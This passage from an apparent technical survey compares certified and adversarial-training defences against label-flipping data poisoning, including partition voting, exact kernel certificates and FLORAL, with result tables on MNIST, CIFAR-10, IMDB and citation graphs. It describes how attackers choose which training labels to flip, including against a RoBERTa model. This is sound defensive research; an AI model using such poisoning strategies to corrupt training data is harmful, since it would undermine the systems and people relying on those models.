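At 500 flips, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to get 74.7% of the test images right, while the undefended network already does worse than guessing. At 100 flips, the undefended network's accuracy under attack is still higher than the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy. That comparison favours the undefended network because the attacks were simple. They flipped the labels of training images that were close to the test image or had a large estimated influence on it. A stronger attack could lower the undefended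 network's accuracy further, but no attack with that many flips can bring the smoothed classifier below its certified accuracy.

The high figures at 2,000 flips are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always gives the same answer withstands any number of flips and gets about half of these images right. Very noisy labels may push the smoothed classifier towards such a constant answer. The expected score is (1 − 2q)αᵀy + qΣαᵢ, which approaches half the sum of the weights as q approaches one half. If regularisation has brought that sum below 1, the score drops below ½ and the classifier predicts class 0 whatever the labels are. This would explain why the classifier at q = 0.475 starts at only 73% accuracy and then loses so little.

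Regularisation still helped overall. Without it, the classifier reached almost 100% accuracy on clean data but certified substantially fewer flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels that changed the score most. On these digits, its accuracy under attack stayed within ten percentage points of the certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as q decreased.

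### Results on harder data

The other four data sets gave lower certified accuracies or covered smaller shares of the labels.

| Data set | Training examples | Features | Certified accuracy | Flips | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 30 components extracted without labels | 52.1% | 100 | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 128 numbers from an encoder trained without labels | 50% | 175 | 0.35% |
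| Dogfish | 1,800 | a network trained on ImageNet without dogs or fish | 81.3% | 23 | 1.3% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | averaged word vectors | 53.9% | 100 | 0.4% |

Smoothing showed the clearest benefit on Dogfish. With at most 23 label flips per test image, the attacks could change the undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of the images. The smoothed classifier, with q = 0.0001, still certified correct predictions for 81.3%. It kept half of them with up to about 100 flips, more than 5% of the training set.

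On CIFAR-10, with up to 427 labels flipped (0.85% of the total), certified accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing. The best noise level was low here as well, at q = 0.012. (The paper's text gives 0.12 for the 50% figure, but its table fits 0.012.) Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need less label noise, because their classifiers are easier to disturb.

On the film reviews, the classifier was about 79% accurate without an attack at both q = 0.01 and q = 0.1. The certified accuracies are less reliable. All seven values reported for q = 0.01 are multiples of 1/102, which suggests they come from only about a hundred of the 25,000 test reviews, possibly because the high-precision arithmetic was slow. With so few reviews, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 53.9% may be no better than a constant classifier's.

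The data sets with the most examples have the smallest certified shares, but their size is probably not the reason. On the full MNIST set, the classifier certified only 57% of the test images against a single flip. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression reached 90% on the same ten digits with 8,000 training images. The 30 components evidently discard much of what distinguishes the digits, and a classifier with little confidence in its answers can't win the vote by a large margin. For the digits 1 and 7 and for Dogfish, Rosenfeld and colleagues used better features, but the networks that produced them were trained on labels of other classes, which a defender who copies this has to trust.

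### Linear models and small shares

The proof behind the certificate holds for any learning algorithm, but the shortcut that replaces sampling requires a prediction that is linear in the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as limited to linear classifiers for this reason. The defender can use a deep network to compute the features, but can't train or fine-tune that network on the suspect labels.

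This restriction matters less with good features. The nearest-neighbour vote on DINOv2 embeddings classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which suggests that a linear model on such features would also do well. Rosenfeld and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier got about 72% right. Better embeddings should therefore raise its certified accuracy considerably, although their experiments can't show by how much.

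Methods that keep the neural network have to return to sampling. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* trains 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Adding label noise to its random samples of the data improved the certificates only on tasks with two classes. The paper's explanation is that the label is the model's only information about what to learn, whereas an image remains recognisable when every pixel is a little noisy. It suggests that future methods use closed-form solutions like Rosenfeld and colleagues' to avoid training so many models.

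The small share of labels covered is the more serious limit. The FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 changed 1,500 labels. A certificate for that many flips would stop the attack, because it would apply to images containing the trigger as well as to ordinary ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to the level of guessing at 427 flips. Collecting more data of the same kind would raise the number of certified flips, but the example with identical features suggests that the certified share would soon level off. The certificate would therefore still not cover an attacker who can poison a fixed percentage of the labels. Covering a larger share requires either a tighter proof or features that separate the classes better.

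## Certified predictions by partition voting and exact certificates

In randomised label smoothing, every classifier in the vote learns from all the labels, so one flipped label can affect them all. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead gives each classifier its own small share of the labels. A flipped label can then affect only one vote, so the certificate follows from counting votes.

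### How partition voting works

The label-poisoning version of partition voting assumes that the attacker can't change the inputs. It takes four steps:

1. Learn features from all the training inputs, without using any labels.
2. Sort the inputs by a rule that ignores the labels, such as their pixel values, and deal them out in turn to k parts, like cards.
3. Train one classifier for each part, using the shared features and only that part's labels.
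4. Let every classifier vote on the test input. The class with the most votes wins, and the class with the lower number wins a tie.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture, with 600 votes for "cat", 250 for "dog" and the rest for other classes. One flipped label changes the training data of one classifier, so it can change at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from cat to dog, which narrows the gap of 350 by two. After 175 flips, the two classes could be level at 425 votes each, and cat still wins if it has the lower class number. The prediction therefore has a certificate for 175 flips. If dog has the lower number, the certificate covers 174. In general, for N₁ votes for the winner and N₂ for the runner-up,

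r = (N₁ − N₂) / 2, rounded down,

where N₂ includes one extra vote if the runner-up would win a tie.

The argument works for any kind of classifier, including deep networks, as long as a part with unchanged labels always produces the same classifier. To make training repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

They also considered giving each classifier a random subset of the labels. With 60,000 examples and 50 labels per classifier, 200 flipped labels would affect 15.4% of random subsets on average, and at most 16.7% of the parts in a non-overlapping split. Random subsets would allow a slightly stronger certificate in theory, but the defender would have to estimate the vote from a limited number of classifiers, which would probably cancel out the gain.

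### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The table shows how many flips they could certify for at least half of the test images. An image counts only if the vote also classifies it correctly.

| Data set | Models trained | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips certified | Share of labels |
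|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.4% |

These were the best results at the time. Randomised smoothing had reached 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST by the same measure, with much lower accuracy on clean data.

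Training took 10 to 20 seconds per model in the largest MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs. One graphics card would need about eight hours for the 3,000 MNIST models and five and a half for the 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, plus the time to learn the features once. The models are independent, so they can be trained in parallel on several machines.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the inputs are clean. If an attacker can also add or remove whole examples, the classifiers can no longer share features learned from all the inputs. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could then certify half of the images against only nine insertions or deletions.

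### A limit set by the labels per model

Even a unanimous vote among k classifiers certifies at most k/2 flips. If each classifier gets s labels, there are n/s classifiers, so the certified share of the labels can't exceed

(n/s) / 2 ÷ n = 1 / (2s).

With 50 labels per classifier, the limit is 1% of the training labels, whatever the size of the training set. The CIFAR-10 vote reached 0.8% at this setting, and the votes with fewer models came very close to their limits of 25 and 125 flips. A larger data set allows more classifiers and more certified flips, but the certified share stays the same unless each classifier can learn from fewer labels.

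Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case of this on the digits 1 and 7, giving each classifier a single label. They first divided the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each classifier gives its one label to every image in the same cluster as its training image, and the opposite label to the rest. The vote classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and each of those predictions withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This is possible because the two digits form two clean clusters, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each cluster contains.

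Tasks with many classes are much harder. If each classifier needs about one label per class, s is roughly K and the limit is 1/(2K), which is 5% for ten classes and 0.05% for ImageNet's thousand, or 640 flips among 1.28 million labels. The limit isn't strict, because a class can win the vote even if some classifiers were trained without an example of it. But the number of classes is still a more serious obstacle for partition voting than the number of examples.

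The FLIP attack changed 3% of CIFAR-10's labels, so a certificate against it would need more than 3,000 classifiers that nearly all agree, each trained with at most 16 labels. Levine and Feizi's classifiers were only 75.8% accurate with 50 labels each. Features that separate the classes better might make such a certificate possible.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Partition voting treats a single flipped label as enough to change a classifier's vote. Most classifiers withstand more, so the certificate often understates how many flips a prediction can withstand. An exact certificate gives the true number, but to compute it the defender has to solve the attacker's two-level problem, in which testing each candidate set of flips requires training a new model.

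This is easier for very wide neural networks. As a network's layers get wider, each parameter has to move less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like a kernel method. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the network's gradients are for two inputs:

Qᵢⱼ = average of ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ) over random starting parameters.

If two inputs have similar gradients, a training step on one also changes the network's output for the other. An infinitely wide network trained with an SVM's loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. If the network is trained with a regularised squared error instead, its predictions match those of kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares.

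### LabelCert: integer programming

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) used this equivalence to derive the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack. Its method, LabelCert, looks for the set of label flips that most damages one prediction.

Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a list of equations and inequalities identifies its solution exactly. LabelCert adds these to the attacker's problem as constraints, which leaves one level instead of two. Some constraints contain products that an integer-programming solver can't handle directly, such as α · y, where y is a label (−1 or 1) and α is the weight that the SVM gives the example, between 0 and a limit C. LabelCert replaces each such product with a new variable z and requires that

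−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α.

These inequalities force z to equal α when y = 1 and −α when y = −1, which makes both the replacement and the certificate exact. If the lowest score the solver can reach still has the original sign, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction.

Each training label adds three yes-or-no variables to the problem. One indicates whether the attacker flips the label, and the other two indicate whether α is at its lower or upper limit. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues used 10 or 20 labels per class in most of their tests, and later papers put the practical limit at between one hundred and a few hundred labels.

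LabelCert can also compute a collective certificate, which gives the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change. Computing it adds a yes-or-no variable for every test example.

The collective certificates were much stronger than the pointwise ones. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested a two-class version of Cora-ML, a graph of papers linked by citations, with only 20 training labels, so a poisoning rate of 20% meant four flips. No prediction by any of the tested networks withstood the four flips that were worst for it. But for the networks they compared, no single set of four flips could change more than 60% of the predictions on average. Pointwise certificates may therefore greatly understate how well a model withstands an attacker who must use one poisoned training set for all predictions.

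Going from one flipped label to two reduced the share of unchanged predictions by more than 25 percentage points for two of the networks, but going from four to five reduced it by only 0.8 points. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other data sets and could not explain them.

### ScaLabelCert: sort the effects and flip the largest

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented ScaLabelCert, which computes exact certificates for some wide networks in polynomial time. The simplest case is kernel regression with two classes, labelled −1 and 1. Let Q be the kernel matrix of the training examples, q the list of similarities between the test input and each training input, and λ the strength of the regularisation. The score is

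w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, where w = (Q + λI)⁻¹ q,

and its sign gives the prediction. The weights w depend only on the inputs, so the defender knows exactly what each flip would do without training another model.

The table shows an example with five training labels. Each effect is the label multiplied by its weight.

| Example | Label | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
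| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The effects add up to 1.1, so the model predicts class 1. Flipping a label reverses its effect, which lowers the score by twice that effect. The algorithm flips the largest effect first:

- Flipping A lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.1. The prediction stays the same.
- Flipping B as well lowers it by another 0.8, to −0.7. The prediction changes.

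No single flip can lower the score by more than 1.0, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip. The same reasoning works for any number of flips. If flipping the k labels with the largest effects doesn't change the prediction, no other set of k flips will, because their effects can't add up to more. (For a prediction of class −1, the algorithm reverses all the signs first.) Sorting n effects takes about n log n steps.

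With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class. For each rival to the winning class, the algorithm finds the fewest label flips that would let the rival overtake the winner. Flipping an example from the winning class to the rival closes the gap by twice the example's weight, while flipping one from a third class closes it by the weight. The smallest of these counts gives the exact certificate, and computing it takes about K · n log n steps.

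For SVMs, the weights α normally depend on the labels, so this shortcut fails. Mohgaonkar and colleagues restore it by making C, the upper limit on each α, very small. If C times the largest row sum of |Qᵢⱼ| is at most 1, raising any α improves the training objective whatever the labels are. Every α therefore equals C, and the score becomes a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the test input.

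Such an SVM is much simpler than an ordinary one. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a network without a non-linear activation on top of features learned without labels. Its kernel is essentially the inner product of two feature vectors, so the SVM compares a test image with the sum of each class's features, much as Dey and Islam's prototype check compared images with class averages. Flipping one label moves one image out of a sum of 5,000, which changes the result very little.

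This model still had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of CIFAR-10's labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models can't certify any image beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on clean data remains competitive when C is small, although a later paper by some of the same researchers describes the loss of accuracy as a drawback of the method.

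The sorting step also works for the linear classifier that Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed, because its score is a weighted sum of the labels. With a linear model, the defender can therefore get a certificate without smoothing. In the earlier example with 100 identical inputs, sorting would show that the unsmoothed classifier withstands exactly 40 flips, while the smoothed version certified at most 16.

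### EnsembleCert: how many flips each part withstands

EnsembleCert, from the same paper, combines exact certificates with partition voting. It first computes how many label flips would make each part's model vote for each class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest total flips.

Suppose five models vote 4 to 1 for cat over dog. Dog wins if two of the cat votes switch. The ordinary certificate assumes that one label flip can switch a vote, so it guarantees the prediction against only one flip. If the four cat models need 3, 5, 6 and 8 flips to switch to dog, the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips, and the prediction withstands seven.

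With more than two classes, an attacker can also move a vote from the winner to a third class, which narrows the gap by one instead of two. Closing the gap with as few flips as possible is then a knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves in about K · k² steps for k parts. Finding the exact number of flips needed to make one model predict a particular class is NP-hard with more than two classes, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds on that number, which were nearly equal in most of the experiments.

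On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression and strong regularisation (λ = 100), the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report this as a 26.5% gain from using fewer parts. On MNIST, with λ = 0.1, the certificate was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. They conclude that strong guarantees don't require thousands of models.

Ten parts beat a thousand only when both votes use the same heavily regularised models. With weak regularisation (λ = 0.01), a few label flips could change each CIFAR-10 model's prediction, and the certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models reached a median of 392 flips, well above Mohgaonkar and colleagues' 219. Levine and Feizi's median is also a stricter measure, because it covers all test images rather than only correctly classified ones.

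Partitioning can weaken a robust model. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression trained on all the data kept almost 80% certified accuracy at a number of label flips where the best ensemble of such models, with 10 parts, had none. Each model in that ensemble trained on only a tenth of the 13,000 labels, so it had fewer labels with which to average out the wrong ones.

### Time and memory

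EnsembleCert computed its certificates on ordinary processors and used graphics cards only for the kernels. On CIFAR-10, certifying one test image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. On MNIST, the times ranged from 8 seconds to about four minutes. These are averages over batches of 100 images and include training. At these rates, 10,000 test images would take between 14 hours and four weeks of computing, which several machines can share. The number of parts is the main reason for the long times, because the running time of the knapsack step grows with its square.

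Memory use depends on the method. Kernel regression needs the full kernel matrix, which takes 20 GB for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images at 8 bytes per entry. For this reason, Mohgaonkar and colleagues didn't run it on the full CIFAR-10 or MNIST datasets. Splitting the data into ten parts leaves ten matrices of 200 MB, which the defender can process one at a time. The small-C SVM needs only the similarities between the test input and the training examples, so it avoids the matrix.

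Kernel regression can also avoid the matrix if the kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, as it essentially was in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The defender can then calculate the weights as Rosenfeld and colleagues did. For ImageNet, sorting the effects for all 999 rival classes would take roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁰ steps per test image, or about a quarter of a second on the slow machine from the earlier examples. An exact certificate for a regularised linear model on good features should therefore be practical even for ImageNet, although the paper's largest experiments used 60,000 images.

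### What infinite width leaves out

A real network has finite width, so its output differs from the kernel method's. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on this difference that is proportional to ln(w)/√w, where w is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer. The probability that the bound holds approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing w from 1,000 to a million reduces ln(w)/√w from 0.22 to 0.014, so the bound shrinks only by a factor of about 16.

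The difference matters most near the limit of what the certificate covers. In the five-label example, the score after one flip is only 0.1, so a finite network whose score deviates by more than that could make a different prediction. A defender could require the score to stay above a safety margin, but choosing the margin would require knowing the constants in the bound.

Using the kernel method as the classifier avoids the problem, because the certificate is exact for that method. But an infinitely wide network of this kind doesn't learn new features during training, and feature learning is much of what makes ordinary deep networks effective. In the image experiments, the features came from a separate network trained without labels. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate doesn't cover a network that the defender fine-tunes on the suspect labels.

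### Tracking parameters through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify ordinary networks of finite width without changing how they learn. Their algorithm follows the usual training steps but records a range for every parameter, wide enough to include any value that an attack could produce:

1. Start with the known initial parameters, so that every range has zero width.
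2. For each example in a batch, bound the gradient over all parameters within the current ranges, both with the given label and with any label the attacker could substitute.
3. For each parameter, add up the bounds, assuming that the attacker changes the examples that move this parameter furthest.
4. Widen the ranges accordingly and continue with the next batch.

After training, the algorithm bounds the output for a test input over all parameters within the final ranges. If the predicted class always has the highest score, the algorithm certifies the prediction.

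The ranges are loose because step 3 treats each parameter separately. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the attacker can flip one label. Flipping example A moves the first parameter by 1, and flipping example B moves the second by 1. The attacker can't do both, but the ranges include the case where both parameters move. This excess carries over into the next batch and grows. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that the bounds are especially loose with many classes.

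Flipped labels are harder to handle than small changes to the inputs. In a test on two-dimensional data, allowing five flipped labels gave ranges about as wide as allowing 200 slightly altered inputs. The algorithm also allows for r flips in every batch, even though the attacker can make only r in total, because all of them could be in the same batch.

On MNIST, with 32 features per image, the method certified more images than randomised smoothing for small numbers of label flips, but it never did better than Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared it with ScaLabelCert by training a linear layer on CIFAR-10 features for two passes through the data, and ScaLabelCert had much higher certified accuracy.

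The method did better on an easier task. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans and fine-tuned its last layers on a new type of abnormality, in batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the new type's images. Having two classes, large batches and few trainable layers helps keep the ranges narrow.

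Its main advantage is that it needs less computation. The simplest version takes at most four times as many operations as ordinary training, and its running time was typically less than double. It trains one model instead of thousands and never builds a kernel matrix. It does not scale because its bounds are loose, and they get looser with depth, longer training and more classes. A follow-up, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), extends the framework to unlearning and differential privacy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact bounds, which Sosnin and colleagues had suggested as future work.

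### Graphs with few labels

Partition voting needs enough labels to divide among its models, and graph data often have very few. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the full Cora-ML network, which has 2,810 papers in seven classes. With 80 parts, each model gets only about ten labels, and the vote's accuracy falls to around 40%, compared with 79% for a single graph network trained on all the labels.

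Their method gives each model more labels by guessing the missing ones:

1. Spread the labels of each part along the graph's links, so that unlabelled nodes take on the labels of their neighbours.
2. Add the 50 most confident guesses per class to that part's training labels.
3. Train a graph network on the enlarged set, and add its own most confident predictions in the same way.
4. Train the final network for the part and let it vote.

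A flipped label can lead to many wrong guesses, but they all stay within the same part, so it still changes at most one vote. The certificate is therefore the same as Levine and Feizi's. On most of the data sets, the guessed labels raised the vote's accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

The table shows some of the graphs they tested and the training time on a single older graphics card.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Classes | Training labels | Time per part |
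|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 843 | 6.4 seconds |
| Wiki-CS | 11,701 | 216,123 | 10 | 586 | 3.1 seconds |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 5,915 | 2.7 seconds |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 9,600 | 40.9 seconds |

Even on the largest graph, 100 parts would take little more than an hour. The limit of 1/(2s) still applies, but each model now needs fewer real labels. The vote can certify at most 40 flips with 80 parts on Cora-ML and at most 250 flips with 500 parts on PubMed, which is more than 4% of the labels in both cases. On Cora-ML, though, more than about 100 parts would leave some models without any labels.

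The vote also performs comparably to LabelCert on the two-class version of Cora-ML, which is small enough for both methods. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the vote and 68.7% for LabelCert, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 10% flipped, it was 36.2% for the vote and 32.6% for LabelCert. LabelCert's certificates are exact, so the vote's lead at 10% must come from a more robust classifier rather than a tighter proof.

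The guesses rely on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. On artificial graphs, the method started to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a similar citation network, 81% of links do. The same framework can certify against added or removed links, but it then has to predict missing links for every part, which takes too long on a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv.

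## Adversarial training with flipped labels, and the defences compared on the same data

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns so that it might withstand similar attacks later, but doesn't certify that it will. Researchers first used it to protect networks against small changes to test inputs. Bal and colleagues adapted it to label poisoning in a method called FLORAL, short for Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning. Their paper is also the source of the claim that several older defences don't scale, and it compares most of those defences with FLORAL on the same data.

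### How FLORAL works

FLORAL trains an SVM with a kernel. Training gives each example i a weight αᵢ between 0 and a limit C, and chooses the weights to minimise

½ Σ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ − Σ αᵢ, subject to Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The first sum runs over all pairs of examples, the labels yᵢ are −1 or 1, and Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between examples i and j. Examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin get a weight of 0. The others, the support vectors, determine the boundary.

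All the weights start at 0, so the algorithm begins with one round of ordinary training. Each later round has four steps:

1. List the B examples with the largest weights.
2. Starting from the labels in the data set, flip k labels picked at random from this list.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights, using the flipped labels.
4. Project the weights back to the allowed region, where each αᵢ is between 0 and C and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 for the flipped labels.

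In the experiments, B was twice k. For example, with 500 training examples and k = 50, each round flips the labels of 50 of the 100 examples with the largest weights. The flips last only one round.

Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the model) commits to a choice and a follower (the simulated attacker) responds. They rejected the simpler approach of flipping the labels that raise the SVM's loss most, because those examples tend to lie far from the boundary and because the loss is only a stand-in for the number of errors, which is what the attacker and the defender care about.

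### Why more wrong labels might help

If the data set is clean, the extra flips stop the model from depending too heavily on a few examples. If it is already poisoned, some of the flips restore correct labels. The gradient for an example's weight is

yᵢ Σⱼ αⱼyⱼKᵢⱼ − 1.

For a mislabelled example deep inside the other class, the first term is negative, so the gradient is below −1 and each step raises the example's weight until it reaches C. Mislabelled examples therefore tend to appear on the list.

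Since B = 2k, an example on the list has its label flipped in about half of the rounds. Averaged over many rounds, it pulls the boundary equally in both directions. FLORAL may therefore work much like a targeted version of the 2011 kernel correction, which multiplies the similarity between examples by (1 − 2μ)², where μ is the assumed flip rate. This factor is zero at μ = ½. Bal and colleagues don't make this comparison.

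The FLORAL paper reports that the method restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels on Moon, an artificial data set of interlocking crescents. At the largest setting tested, FLORAL flips 25% of all training labels in each round, and choosing those labels at random would also restore 25% of the poisoned ones. The paper doesn't report how many correct labels FLORAL corrupts.

### Projection, memory and time

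A gradient step usually breaks the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The projection finds the nearest allowed weights by subtracting μyᵢ from each weight αᵢ, with the same μ throughout (unrelated to the flip rate above), and then clipping the results to between 0 and C.

Suppose C = 1, three examples have the labels 1, 1 and −1, and the gradient step has left them with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights add up to 1.5 for class 1 and 0.3 for class −1. With μ = 0.4, the new weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and the weights for each class add up to 0.7.

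For larger problems, the algorithm starts with μ = 0, clips the weights, and notes which ones lie strictly between 0 and C. It then recomputes μ from

μ = (C · Σ yᵢ over examples at C + Σ zᵢyᵢ over examples in between) / (number in between),

where zᵢ is the weight before projection. It repeats this until μ stops changing. Each pass takes about n operations. A general-purpose solver that ignored the structure of the problem could take on the order of n³, or 8 × 10¹² for 20,000 examples.

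The projection is fast, but the gradient requires the full n by n kernel matrix. For the 20,000 film reviews in the largest experiment, the matrix occupies 3.2 GB. Computing it from 768 numbers per review takes about 3 × 10¹¹ multiplications, and 1,000 rounds of training take another 4 × 10¹¹. The slow machine from the earlier examples would do both in about seven seconds.

ImageNet's matrix would be too large to store, so FLORAL would have to recompute it in blocks in every round. An accelerator would need three and a half hours to run 1,000 rounds on just one two-class problem. The paper describes a version for more classes that trains one SVM per class, but all of its experiments have two classes.

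### What the convergence theorem promises

An equilibrium is a set of weights and flips in which neither side would change its choice. The theorem shows that if FLORAL starts close enough to an equilibrium and the step size is small enough, the weights stay close and converge to it. Near the equilibrium, the same k examples keep the largest weights, so the flips stop changing and the remaining training is ordinary SVM training.

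Several conditions separate this from the algorithm in the experiments:

- The proof assumes that the simulated attacker always flips the k largest weights. FLORAL picks k at random from a longer list, so the labels keep changing and the weights keep moving unless the step size shrinks.
- The proof also assumes no ties. In an SVM, every example on the wrong side of its margin ends up with a weight of exactly C, so ties are likely when many labels are wrong.
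- The weights start at zero, which may be far from any equilibrium. A second result covers every starting point, but it requires a large gap between the kth and (k + 1)th largest weights, and the required gap grows with k.

The published proof also has a gap. It requires κ, the largest row sum of |I − ηQ|, to be below 1. Here I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and Q is the kernel matrix with each entry multiplied by the labels of its two examples. A small enough η does not guarantee this, although the paper states that it does. For instance, if three examples all have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 1 to themselves, κ is (1 − η) + 1.2η = 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 for every small positive η. The condition holds only if each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. With 20,000 examples, the average similarity would have to be below 0.00005.

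The conclusion for fixed flips is probably still correct, because training is then a convex problem and a standard argument using Euclidean distance shows that projected gradient descent converges.

Even with a complete proof, the theorem would show only that the training procedure converges. It would not establish that the final model is accurate, or how many flipped labels a prediction can withstand.

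### The scaling claim against its own tables

Bal and colleagues claim in their review of related work that the older defences scale badly, but they give no measurements to support this and report no running times for any method, including FLORAL. They also say that the estimates behind K-LID-SVM, the weighting defence based on local intrinsic dimension, take a lot of computation. However, Weerasinghe and colleagues had noticed no significant difference in running time between the defences they tested.

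FLORAL has no computational advantage either. Its RBF kernel depends on the distance between every pair of examples, which relabelling and DBSCAN also compute, so a machine that can build FLORAL's kernel matrix can also run a nearest-neighbour search on the same data. The linear classifier behind randomised label smoothing needs only about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications on the film reviews, a small fraction of that work.

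The paper's only specific argument is that Curie works less well in high dimensions because it relies on distances. The same argument applies to the RBF kernel. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 784 coordinates, a kernel scaled to the average squared distance gives a typical similarity of 0.37 within a class and 0.33 between classes. That difference may be enough for an SVM, but it comes from the same distances that Curie uses.

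The largest comparison used IMDB film reviews, with 20,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The attack flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Curie | K-LID-SVM | Kernel correction | Relabelling | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
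| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
| 30% | 88.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| 35% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 70.6 | 77.2 |

Curie's accuracy on this data set was within half a percentage point of FLORAL's at every poisoning rate. At 40% poisoning, FLORAL was only about half a point more accurate than a plain SVM. That gain may be real, but a single accuracy measured on 25,000 test reviews has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the tables don't show how much the five runs varied.

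Relabelling lost almost nothing at 10% poisoning but failed at high rates, dropping to 70.6%. Size and dimension alone can't explain the drop, because every row of the table has the same number of reviews and the same 768 dimensions. A more likely cause is that the attacker's flips formed local majorities.

Tests on smaller data sets support this. The next table gives final accuracy with 25% of the labels flipped. Moon has 500 training points in two dimensions, and MNIST 1/7 has 784-pixel images of the digits 1 and 7. ALFA-tilt is a variant of ALFA that tries to rotate the boundary, and the greedy attack comes from Paudice and colleagues' paper.

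| Data and attack | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Curie | Relabelling | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, points far from the boundary | 76.8 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Moon, ALFA | 76.3 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Moon, ALFA-tilt | 82.4 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 70.8 |
| Moon, greedy | 90.3 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| MNIST 1/7, largest SVM weights | 83.0 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
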